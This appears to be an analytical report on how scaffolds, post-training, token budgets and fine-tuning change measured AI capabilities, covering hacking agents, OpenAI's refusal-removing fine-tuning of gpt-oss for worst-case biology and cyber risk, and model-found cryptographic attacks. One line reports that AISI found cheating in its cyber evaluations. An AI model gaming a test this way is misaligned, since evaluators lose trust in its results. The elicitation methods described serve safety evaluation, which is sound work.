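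Post-training raised the ratio of successes to failures about eightfold, while the scaffold work raised it only about 1.4-fold. ARC Evals found that post-training helped about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best scaffold. OpenAI has not published training compute figures for those two generations, but Davidson and colleagues used common estimates to put the difference at roughly tenfold. That would give post-training a CEG of very roughly 10 on these tasks.

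ARC Evals says its estimates might be too high because of how it chose tasks, as well as because of the hasty prompts for the base model. The testers chose tasks of a difficulty that would show differences between these agents, and they kept some task families only after an agent had succeeded at least once. A more even spread of difficulty would probably have shown smaller differences.

Other reasons suggest the tests may have understated the possible gains. The tasks did not focus on dangerous abilities. OpenAI may have done less to improve those, so easy gains might remain there. OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not offer RL, and the testers left out some obvious techniques, such as fine-tuning the agent on human demonstrations.

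Two popular open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than the testers' simplest scaffold with the same model. A low score can therefore come from a poor scaffold, even an established one.

The experiment supports giving a base model at least some training in following instructions and acting as an agent before concluding that it lacks an ability. Once the developer has done that training well, a better scaffold may add much less, but the evidence for this comes from one family of models from 2023.

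### Strong models in simple scaffolds

Developers now train models to use tools, and companies have put a great deal of work into coding scaffolds such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, so these products might get much more out of a model than a tester's general-purpose scaffold does. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task.

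METR's usual scaffolds are simple by comparison. In ReAct, the model acts, sees the result and repeats. Triframe adds an adviser and a vote among several proposed actions. METR repeatedly resampled its results to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR also gave Claude Code four times as many tokens, and the preliminary result barely changed.

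The comparison has limits. People who use Claude Code and Codex mostly check in on the work, but in METR's tests the agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although there was no user to reply. METR also used the general GPT-5 rather than the version OpenAI had trained for Codex, though it doubts that the Codex version would have more than doubled the time horizon. The later Opus 4.6 is already too capable for METR's tasks to measure accurately, as a writer speaking for METR agrees in a comment on *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*.

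Tests on newer models have given similar results. *SWE-Serve* (2026) sets 53 engineering tasks on the software that companies use to run AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored 75.5% in a minimal scaffold called mini-SWE-agent. In their makers' own scaffolds, Sol scored 73.6% (Codex) and Opus scored 69.8% (Claude Code). The larger drop is about three tasks, so it may be chance, but there is no sign that the makers' scaffolds have an advantage. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can find unreported bugs in interactive software, ran GPT-5.6 Luna in five scaffolds. A well-matched scaffold helped, but most of the variation among agents came from differences between models.

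*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) is the most detailed study of how much scaffold a strong model needs. The researchers kept the model, hardware and time limit fixed and added parts of the scaffold one at a time. Their agents had to build machine-learning systems for tasks from past public competitions, and the main measure was how often those systems would have won a medal.

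The first comparison had by far the largest effect. In one version, the model wrote a complete program as text, and the scaffold ran it and returned any error message. In the other, the model could open files, run commands and correct its own work. This direct access greatly improved results for leading models and also helped a weaker one.

Beyond that, more complex scaffolds brought no significant improvement. Four different strategies for searching through solutions gave nearly the same results. A single agent that worked for 24 hours won medals in 55.7% of its runs. When the scaffold encouraged it to delegate to helpers, the rate was 45.2%. With three agents working in parallel, the rate was 52.4%, and when those three could send each other messages, it was 33.3%. The parallel agents sometimes produced a better solution, and choosing the best one with hindsight would have raised their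 rate to 60.7%. But the system could not identify the best solution, which is another instance of the imperfect checker problem.

Brilliantov and colleagues also compared the simple agent with four published scaffolds built for this kind of work. When all ran on GLM 5.2, the simple agent won medals on 62.5% of tasks, compared with 47.1% for the best of the four. The researchers tuned their own agent, which may have favoured it, although they also repaired faults in the competing systems. With the smaller model Gemma 4 31B, one of the elaborate scaffolds scored higher on average, but the margins of error overlapped.

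These results extend the pattern from GPT-4 to much stronger models. They also show that access to a working computer, which is part of the scaffold, can still bring a large gain. A tester who just asks a modern model for an answer in a chat window may therefore badly underestimate it, but will probably miss much less by giving it a shell, a file system and plenty of time, at least on coding and similar work.

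### Where the scaffold still makes a large difference

Scaffolds may matter more elsewhere than coding benchmarks suggest. Hu and colleagues compared simple and elaborate scaffolds on several kinds of software work and found two opposite trends.

The first concerned repairing reported bugs, where stronger models seemed to gain less from an elaborate scaffold. OpenHands, an elaborate scaffold, beat the minimal mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 points with the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. On a harder set of repairs, the newest DeepSeek model scored 34.3% in an elaborate scaffold and 33.7% in the minimal one.

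The reverse was true for writing a whole program from scratch. Only the strongest models could make consistent use of an elaborate scaffold. Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9 in the minimal scaffold and 52.3 in Claude Code. In one example, the agent had to reproduce an existing program and could test the original to see how it behaved. In the minimal scaffold, it ran 133 tests, and its version passed 25% of the final checks. In a fuller scaffold, it ran 43 tests and passed 68%, apparently because it spent its effort on the program's main functions.

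Hu and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained models heavily on bug repair, which would leave little for the scaffold to add. If so, small gains on familiar benchmarks don't reliably predict the gains on unfamiliar tasks. The study also turned off the models' extended reasoning and limited the number of steps, so the gains might differ without these restrictions.

A test of general assistance gave a larger effect. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, the best and worst scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.7 differed by 28 points, more than for either of Anthropic's smaller models. This contradicted Starace's advance prediction that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. For GPT-5.5, the difference was only 6 points.

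The 28-point figure leaves out runs that failed because of a software fault, and counting those as wrong answers halves the difference to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had a different web tool from the other two, which may explain some of the gap. Chance alone will usually produce some gap too, because the difference between the best and worst of three scores can never be negative. Still, 14 points is nearly twice what ARC Evals gained from all its scaffold work on GPT-4. Starace also cites an earlier coding result in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% with little elicitation and 62.2% with much more.

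Gundlach, Brown and colleagues make the strongest claim for scaffolds. They analysed a public leaderboard that records accuracy and cost for 18 models. In some cases, moving a model from a general scaffold to one built for the benchmark gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. They estimate that progress in AI methods cuts prices about tenfold per year, so the largest savings were equivalent to about two years of progress. After they adjusted for cost and benchmark, scaffolds explained more of the variation in scores than models did.

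*SWEeper-Bench* measured something different, which may be why this finding seems to contradict it. Better models usually cost more to run, so adjusting for cost probably removes part of their advantage. The general baseline scaffold was also unusual, because the model had to take every action by writing Python code. Gundlach and colleagues warn that the specialised scaffolds may suit their benchmarks too closely to work elsewhere.

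If the cost per attempt falls a hundredfold, a tester with a fixed budget can make a hundred times as many attempts, which can reveal an ability that fewer attempts might have missed.

*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four general scaffolds with four main models on six benchmarks, in about 52,000 runs. No scaffold was best everywhere, and their ranking changed with the model and the task. Using more tokens did not reliably improve results. The team also recorded how often a run ended normally and delivered something the grader could read. Some runs did not, so a low score does not always mean the model could not do the task. For a checkpoint test, trying several scaffolds and keeping the best result is safer than relying on the one that suited the previous model.

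### When a strong model writes the scaffold

AI models can now build scaffolds themselves. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had one model (the builder) write a scaffold for another (the target). The target answered questions about what people in a story know, believe or want. The builder could practise on 195 questions with answers, and the researchers then tested the finished scaffold on 3,900 questions. The target's weights stayed the same throughout.

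Five builders worked on both target models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.5-flash. GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy rose from 0.488 to 0.750, a gain of 0.262. Gemini-3.5-flash, which started much higher, rose from 0.761 to 0.871, a gain of 0.110. The best single scaffold raised GPT-5.4-mini to 0.912, well above the 0.619 that the larger GPT-5.4 scored without a scaffold.

Qian and colleagues conclude that the gain depends mostly on how much room the target has to improve. This is partly arithmetic, because a model that is already right 98% of the time can gain at most two percentage points. The ratio of right to wrong answers is a fairer comparison. It roughly tripled for the weaker model and doubled for the stronger one, so the difference between them is smaller than the raw gains suggest.

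Scaffolds made Gemini-3.5-flash worse in 9 of the 20 combinations of builder and benchmark, usually on tests where it had already done well. On one of these, its average accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.96. GPT-5.4-mini did not get worse in any of its 20. Extra rules and instructions can apparently disrupt a model that would have answered correctly without them.

Much of the system's improvement came from code that the builders wrote rather than from the target model. The builders often found regularities in the questions and wrote ordinary programs to answer them. On the benchmark that was easiest to reduce to rules, such programs answered about 94% of the questions without using the target model. Scaffolds that relied more on programs also tended to score higher, and in one of the best runs the target model answered no questions.

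No test of GPT-5.4-mini alone could have uncovered that ability, and the same is true of abilities that come from any tool connected later. The builder only has to write the scaffold once, and then anyone with the code can use it with a weak model. A stronger builder is not strictly necessary, since GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy still rose by 0.17 to 0.22 when it wrote its own scaffold.

The method depends on tasks that follow rules and on examples with known answers. It worked less well on questions about what one person thinks another believes about a third. Few real projects come with 195 solved examples, so gains this large probably do not carry over to long, open-ended work.

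### Ten thousand agents on one problem

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, by showing that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the group consisted of 10,000 autonomous agents running on a model that the public could not use. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the effort had begun a week earlier and cost millions of dollars.

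This result does not prove how much a scaffold can add, because the underlying model changed along with the number of agents and the amount of inference compute. OpenAI described the model as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". The dispute over credit adds further uncertainty, because a hint about the right method would have helped almost any system.

OpenAI reported no comparison that would separate these causes. One useful test would be to run the older Astra model in the same 10,000-agent system. Another would be to give the new model the same total compute in 10,000 separate sessions, with no communication among them. Brilliantov and colleagues found no benefit from communication among three agents, but their experiment is too small to predict the outcome. If the separate sessions also found a proof, the model and the number of attempts would explain the success, and coordination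 would have added little.

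## How much do dangerous abilities in particular rise?

The experiments described so far mostly measured gains in mathematics, programming and general assistance. Performance on dangerous tasks may improve more, because developers train their models mainly for work that customers pay for, which could leave easy improvements in hacking or weapons-related biology for someone else to find. It may also improve less, because some of these tasks require specialised knowledge or laboratory experience that a better prompt or scaffold can't supply. A developer that based its safety buffer on ordinary benchmarks would make it too small in the first case and too large in the second.

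### What $36 adds to a hacking agent

Tests of hacking ability often use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player must break into a deliberately vulnerable program or system to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, measured how much a small amount of compute could improve an agent at these challenges. They used one open model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion weights, and limited themselves to eight hours of computing on a single high-end AI chip, at a cost of less than $36. They also ruled out help from people, stronger models or other outside sources.

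In a single attempt, the agent solved an average of 58% (about 21) of 36 test challenges from a competition for high-school students. The best method raised this by more than 40% in relative terms, to at least 81% (about 29).

The team tried five methods. Three used compute while the agent worked on its target: restarting after a failure, allowing more rounds of action per attempt, and having the model read its failed attempt and rewrite its instructions before the next one. The other two prepared the agent in advance. In one, the model practised on 54 separate challenges, and the team fine-tuned it on its 33 successful runs. In the other, the model repeatedly redesigned its own scaffold, and the team kept the designs that did best in practice.

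Rewriting the instructions worked best within the budget. Simply repeating the attempt also helped a lot, although each extra attempt added less than the one before. Fine-tuning on only 33 examples improved the test score at every number of attempts. Training for twice as long made the model's attempts more alike, so making many of them helped less.

Part of the 40% comes from allowing several attempts in the best result but only one in the baseline. Several attempts are realistic for an attacker who has a copy of the target program and can try again at no risk, but not for one facing a live login page that locks the account after a few failures. The second attacker has to prepare in advance, and Wei and colleagues found that preparation used a lot of compute for the improvement it brought.

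Since the system received no outside help, the model must already have had most of the knowledge that the extra challenges required. But these challenges were easy, and no developer's decision depended on the score. The result matters more for test design, because a test that allowed only one attempt would have missed more than a quarter of what this agent could do for $36.

### Larger token budgets

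The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading models in areas critical to national security since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described tests in which AISI and the security company Irregular let agents work much longer than usual on private hacking tasks. AISI raised its limit to 50 million tokens per attempt, and software summarised the older parts of each session to keep it within the model's context window.

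Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, and newer models gained more than older ones. An attempt at the full limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so a single long attempt is cheap, but testing many tasks several times each is expensive.

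AISI's *More compute, more capability* also expressed the gains as time horizons, but for a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. One model's horizon rose from 40 minutes to 4 hours. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because it relies on extending a fitted curve beyond the longest task in the set, which took a human expert 12 hours when AISI described the set in May 2026.

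AISI also found a likely reason for the large effect. The number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task takes millions, and a week of work takes billions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones that matter most for safety.

These comparisons changed only the budget, not the weights or tasks, so they isolate one kind of later gain well. The effect is large enough to change a safety decision. A developer that had decided to act when a model reached a horizon of eight hours would find the same model well below that level with the small budget and well above it with the large one. AISI gives a similar hypothetical example, in which the success rate rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million.

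Some successes may also overstate the models' skill. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### Do hacking tasks gain more than ordinary ones?

To find out whether hacking is unusual, researchers need to run the same test on ordinary tasks. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models in one simple scaffold on five ordinary benchmarks, with much larger budgets than usual. The table gives the average gain in points from the larger budget.

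| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

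McFadyen and colleagues compared these results with AISI's earlier hacking data, in which all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. This seems to support the idea that developers have left more room for improvement on dangerous tasks.

The comparison with software engineering is misleading, though, because the usual token budgets for software tasks are already large. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench when they reached the limit. The hacking data also came from separate runs with a different set of models. Those agents always learned whether they had succeeded, whereas McFadyen and colleagues gave that feedback in only half of the runs on the ordinary benchmarks.

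AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, and this fits the results better than dividing tasks into dangerous and harmless ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and 8.3 points when it did not. An agent that is hacking can easily tell whether it has got into the system. An agent giving medical advice has no equivalent check, and HealthBench scores barely changed. Developers may still neglect hacking in training, but that isn't needed to explain the token-budget results.

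### A hundred thousand dollars on one problem

Even 50 million tokens is little compared with what Anthropic spent attacking HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review in a US government standards competition. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000.

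The attack halves HAWK's effective key size. For the smallest version, a weakened one that HAWK's designers had set as a challenge, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to break.

Several agents worked together in a scaffold with mathematical software and access to published research. One agent dismissed the key idea as infeasible, but another found a way to use it, so a single agent might have missed the attack. The person in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

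The $100,000 is about 10,000 times the average cost of one of AISI's long attempts. Anthropic did not report any small-budget attack on HAWK by the same model, so we cannot tell how much the extra spending added. But the case does show that, with this much spending, a model can do things evaluators rarely test for.

A second result in the same report allows a rough before-and-after comparison. The target was a version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, simplified from the usual 10 rounds of encryption to 7. In its first runs, Claude wrote that nobody could improve on the known attacks and gave up. A researcher told it that models tended not to try because they thought the problem was impossible, and Claude then rewrote its scaffold to look for new ideas. After three more days and three more short messages, it found the main idea for an attack that is 200 to 800 times faster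 than the best previous one.

The messages told the model to keep the same target and look for something worth publishing, and they contained no cryptography. The prompt, the scaffold and the working time all changed, so nobody can say which mattered most. An evaluator who had stopped after the first runs, though, would have recorded a failure.

These cases weaken the argument that scaffolds can't supply missing knowledge, at least in cryptography. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that the HAWK attack combines well-known tools without inventing fundamentally new mathematics. Much of the necessary knowledge was in published papers, which the scaffold let the model access.

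Neither attack would have changed a safety decision by itself, because nobody had put HAWK into use and the attack on simplified AES requires an impractical amount of data. The timing is still a warning. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, it showed that the model could find programming errors in security software, but it told HAWK's designers about a flaw in the mathematics of their scheme only in June. A similar weakness in a cipher that banks rely on could have affected who should have access to the model, and tests costing a few dollars per attempt would probably have missed it.

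Developers can't easily repeat such tests throughout training. Ten problems at this price would cost $1 million per checkpoint. Grading is also slow. Two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the AES attack was correct.

### Worst-case fine-tuning for biology

OpenAI was preparing to publish the weights of gpt-oss, after which it could not take them back. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make the model. They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good RL software and a compute budget of perhaps several million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

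OpenAI started from a near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss-120b, the larger gpt-oss model, and used RL to reward it for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused. For the biology version, OpenAI then continued RL on biology questions, including material from experts, with a web browser available to the model. It compared the result with human experts, three other open models and a version of o3 with its refusals also removed.

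The biggest jump came on long written questions about biological threats. The ordinary version of gpt-oss scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above an approximate expert baseline of 20%. Most of this change came from ending the refusals, so it doesn't measure new knowledge. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the end of refusals and the use of a browser.

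Practical laboratory skill improved less. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that no model reached the median expert's 42% on a test of finding errors in published laboratory procedures, not even the fine-tuned version, although the team had created training data specifically for that skill. On a similar test with unpublished procedures, every model scored below the strong-expert threshold of 36.4%. Having many copies of the model vote on the answers to a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge didn't raise the score.

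This is the best support for the argument that dangerous tasks need something a scaffold can't supply. A model with a browser can find published facts, but much of what makes an experiment work is experience that nobody has written down. The tests were written questions, so they measure this experience only indirectly.

Further pretraining might also supply missing knowledge. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of the gpt-oss pretraining data and roughly halved the amount from several biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which OpenAI had trained without that reduction. Restoring the ordinary biology text might therefore bring little quick improvement, though Wallace and colleagues accept that restoring the hazardous documents could bring more. For models that work with proteins instead of language, AISI reported in October 2026 that filtering the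 pretraining data was effective, but that the effect would not necessarily survive fine-tuning.

OpenAI's safety policy defines "High" biological capability as giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Its Safety Advisory Group decided the fine-tuned model did not reach this level, and OpenAI released gpt-oss. In tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, the fine-tuned model did about as well on average as o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. The fine-tuned model scored 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1, an open model that also had a browser.

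The fine-tuning experiment therefore did not change OpenAI's decision, but it gave OpenAI a much better reason for it. A score of zero on the threat questions would have been meaningless once outsiders could train the refusals away. It is harder to judge how far below the High threshold the model was. The margin may have been small, since OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, another of its systems from that summer, as High in biology.

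Outside reviewers also thought that OpenAI could have done more to draw out the model's abilities. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations. It expected little further gain from repeating all the evaluations with a scaffold that picks the best of several attempts, so it did not fully adopt that recommendation.

### Why the same method did little for hacking

Wallace and colleagues also trained a hacking version of gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges. Its score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error and ended three percentage points below o3's. On five longer exercises, which simulate attacks on whole networks, it and every other model scored zero without hints. The team also tried fine-tuning on successful examples from another model and choosing among several possible actions at each step, but neither added more than four points.

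This seems to conflict with the result from Wei and colleagues, who got a large gain for $36. Some of the difference arises because OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded, so its baseline already included most of the gain from repeated attempts. OpenAI's challenges were also harder. Wallace and colleagues estimate that 367 attempts per challenge would still raise the professional score to 75%. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but not for someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

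The two models had also received different training. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively with RL for general work as an agent. Most of its remaining failures came from managing time badly, making mistakes with its tools and abandoning promising approaches too early, which had little to do with security. The two sources of improvement in biology were also missing, because the model had never refused the hacking tasks and seldom benefited from the browser.

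Focused training in hacking produced no clear improvement, which suggests that ordinary training in programming and tool use had already brought much of the available gain. If developers had neglected hacking, the focused training should have made a clear difference. The evidence is limited because the training set was small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and the scaffold was simple. OpenAI says its capture-the-flag scores are likely lower bounds for similar reasons.

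### Autonomy and revised results

Evaluators also test autonomy, meaning how well a model can carry out long projects without human help. For OpenAI, the most important form of autonomy is the ability to speed up AI research. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune gpt-oss for this. They argued that the model was far from the High level, and that extra training would add little because its normal training already included many software and research tasks. That prediction is plausible, but they did not test it.

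Such gaps are common. A commenter on *AI companies should be safety testing the most capable* recalls helping to start dangerous-capability testing in 2022, when everyone on the team agreed that fine-tuning had to become an important part of it. Almost three years later, the commenter was disappointed that testers still did not normally fine-tune models for the task being tested. If evaluators skip fine-tuning, dangerous abilities may have room to improve that the tests don't measure, even when developers have not neglected those abilities.

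More direct evidence comes from cases where an evaluator retested a model and got a different result. The clearest case is in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which covers six hacking tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. When AISI removed the limit, the model solved the sixth every time as well. The weights and the task were the same, so the model's apparent unreliability on that task came from a shortage of tokens. One task is too little to change a release decision, but this kind of error could affect one.

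The results for Claude Mythos Preview changed more, and for a different reason. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model had completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. The model could not complete a second simulation, which involves industrial control systems. AISI then received a newer checkpoint of the same model, which completed the company attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10.

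With only ten attempts each, the rise from three successes to six could be chance. Completing the industrial simulation is stronger evidence, because no model had done it before. AISI concluded that later versions of one model can meaningfully change AISI's estimates even when the developer announces nothing new. A decision that relied on the model being unable to complete the industrial simulation would have needed revision within weeks. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so neither result shows that the model could break into a well-protected organisation.

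AISI attributes this change to the new checkpoint rather than to better elicitation. Other revisions have nothing to do with the model. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a statistical mistake lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Two months earlier, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had re-estimated horizons on a changed set of tasks and found that the trend depended somewhat on the choice of tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. A revised autonomy score can therefore reflect a new method of measurement rather than a newly discovered ability.

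### No measurement from an unfinished model

None of these studies tested a pretraining checkpoint for a dangerous ability and then repeated the test on the enhanced system that developers eventually built from it. Wei and colleagues, the HAWK project and AISI's token-budget experiments all started with models that had already been through post-training. Wallace and colleagues started from a near-final checkpoint that had been through almost all of OpenAI's own training. AISI's two versions of Mythos Preview come closest to a comparison between checkpoints, but AISI doesn't say how much training separated them.

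The figures for hacking and biology therefore describe gains made after most of the post-training gap has closed. The total gain measured from a test during pretraining could be much larger. ARC Evals found this pattern when it compared a base model with later agents, but few of its tasks involved hacking, and biology was not a main subject.

A developer could fill this gap by keeping a few pretraining checkpoints and running the same dangerous-capability tests on them and on the finished system, with generous budgets and refusals removed. Outsiders could try this with Olmo 3, whose intermediate versions are public, but a model of that size might fail the hardest tests at every stage and reveal little about the largest models.

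## How much of the progress since 2023 came after pretraining?

No study follows one model from pretraining to its finished form, so researchers have to estimate the size of the post-training gap from the benchmark scores, token counts and few clues about training compute that companies release. Most of this work concerns the general progress of leading models since GPT-4 appeared in 2023. The more of that progress came after pretraining, the less of it a test on a pretraining checkpoint could have revealed.

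### Why the shares are hard to assign

Suppose an older model scores 10 on a test. Better pretraining alone would raise the score to 20, better post-training alone would raise it to 30, and both together would raise it to 70. The total gain is 60 points. Pretraining's share is 10 points if we count it first (from 10 to 20) and 40 points if we count it last (from 30 to 70). Averaging the two orders gives pretraining 25 points and post-training 35.

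The gain is hard to divide between pretraining and later training because 30 points appear only when the model has both improvements. Pretraining's share is 17% if its improvement is added first, 67% if it is added second, and 42% if the two orders are averaged. The average splits the 30 points equally, which is a convention rather than a finding about the model.

Some gains may need both pretraining and post-training. In the small-model experiments by Zhang, Neubig and Yue, RL carried a skill into a new setting only when pretraining had included some simple examples from that setting. To work out how much each stage contributed to a real product's improvement, a researcher would need four models: the old and the new base model, each with the old and the new post-training. A company could build all four, but outsiders usually see only the old product and the new one.

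The stages also affect each other. In *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel write that OpenAI pools the data from its post-training projects and reuses it in mid-training. An improvement that began in post-training can then look like a better base model one generation later.

### What the first reasoning models gained

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first widely known "reasoning model", trained with RL to reason at length before answering. Nearly a year later, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated o1's compute-equivalent gain, or how many times more training compute would have brought the same improvement.

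They fitted an S-shaped curve of benchmark score against training compute for OpenAI's ordinary GPT models. They then read off the compute at which the curve reached o1's score and divided it by the compute of GPT-4o, which they took to be o1's starting model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the result was about 9x. Other pairs of models and two mathematics tests gave a wide spread, with a central estimate of around 10x. The reasoning models probably achieved this with less than 20% more training compute than the models they started from.

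Ho and Berg also tried to separate the effects of RL and longer reasoning using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without a long reasoning phase on the same weights. Moving from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 without the reasoning phase accounted for about half of the gain, and switching the phase on accounted for the other half. The halves multiply, so a total gain of 10x would consist of about 3.2x from RL and 3.2x from longer reasoning.

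The researchers call their estimates highly uncertain. Even without its reasoning phase, Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5, so the half of the gain credited to RL partly reflects longer reasoning. The researchers also had to assume that Claude 3.7 was Claude 3.5 with reasoning training added. The gain was uneven, with essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks they examined, and reasoning barely helped with creative writing or with guessing where a photograph was taken.

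### Ord's calculation

Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), used the same data to take account of those extra tokens. Ord plotted Claude 3.7's scores at different reasoning lengths against the number of tokens, on a logarithmic scale, and got a roughly straight line. Extending the line back to the number of tokens that Claude 3.5 had used gives the score Claude 3.7 should get with answers of that length. The calculation is then:

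RL's part = Claude 3.7's expected score at the old length − Claude 3.5's score

longer reasoning's part = Claude 3.7's best score − its expected score at the old length

| Benchmark | RL (points) | Longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the hardest problems in that set, the longer reasoning used up to 30 times as many tokens.

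Like Ho and Berg, Ord assumes that the starting model was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Anthropic also improved the base model in other ways, some of the points in the RL column belong to those improvements, and RL's share is even smaller. The mock AIME figure also depends on the trend staying linear near a score of zero, where it probably curves. Ord tried curved fits too, and RL's share was still the smaller.

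A bigger weakness is that the split depends on the order of counting. Ord counts RL first and longer reasoning last, so every point that needs both is credited to longer reasoning. But Ord also says that RL taught the model to make productive use of the extra tokens. The reverse order starts by giving the old model 30 times as many tokens. If it could do nothing with them, longer reasoning would add nothing by itself, and RL would get all 34 points on MATH. The average of the two orders would then be 20 points for RL and 14 for longer reasoning, which would cut longer reasoning's share from 82% to 41%. The old model could probably have used some of the tokens, for instance through majority voting, so the averaged share would lie between those figures.

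Ho and Berg's even split and Ord's 82% therefore disagree less than they seem to. The first is measured in multiples of compute and the second in percentage points, and the result depends on which factor is credited with a joint effect. Both analyses are consistent with the practical point that a model trained this way scores very differently depending on how long it is allowed to reason.

### Whether more RL keeps paying

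Both calculations cover the step from an ordinary model to an early reasoning model. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord examines what happens when a company keeps adding RL. OpenAI's charts for o1 show that a 100-fold increase in inference compute raised its AIME score from roughly 20% to 80%. The same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%, a slope about half as steep. At that rate, RL compute would have to grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute. A later chart that covers both o1 and o3 agrees fairly well, with a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute raising the score from about 26% to 88%.

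Companies could afford such increases because they started with so little RL. If RL compute grows from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, the total training bill rises by only 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, as xAI indicated it did for Grok 4 in July 2025, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concludes that cheap growth in RL is nearly over, and that most further gains from this approach will have to come from longer reasoning.

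Epoch AI's reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, accepts part of this. When a model can already solve a task with enough inference compute, spending more on inference often seems more efficient than spending more on RL. But the data on how RL scales are thin, and developers have probably made RL much more efficient since o1 and o3. More RL can also enable a model to do tasks it could not do before with any amount of inference compute.

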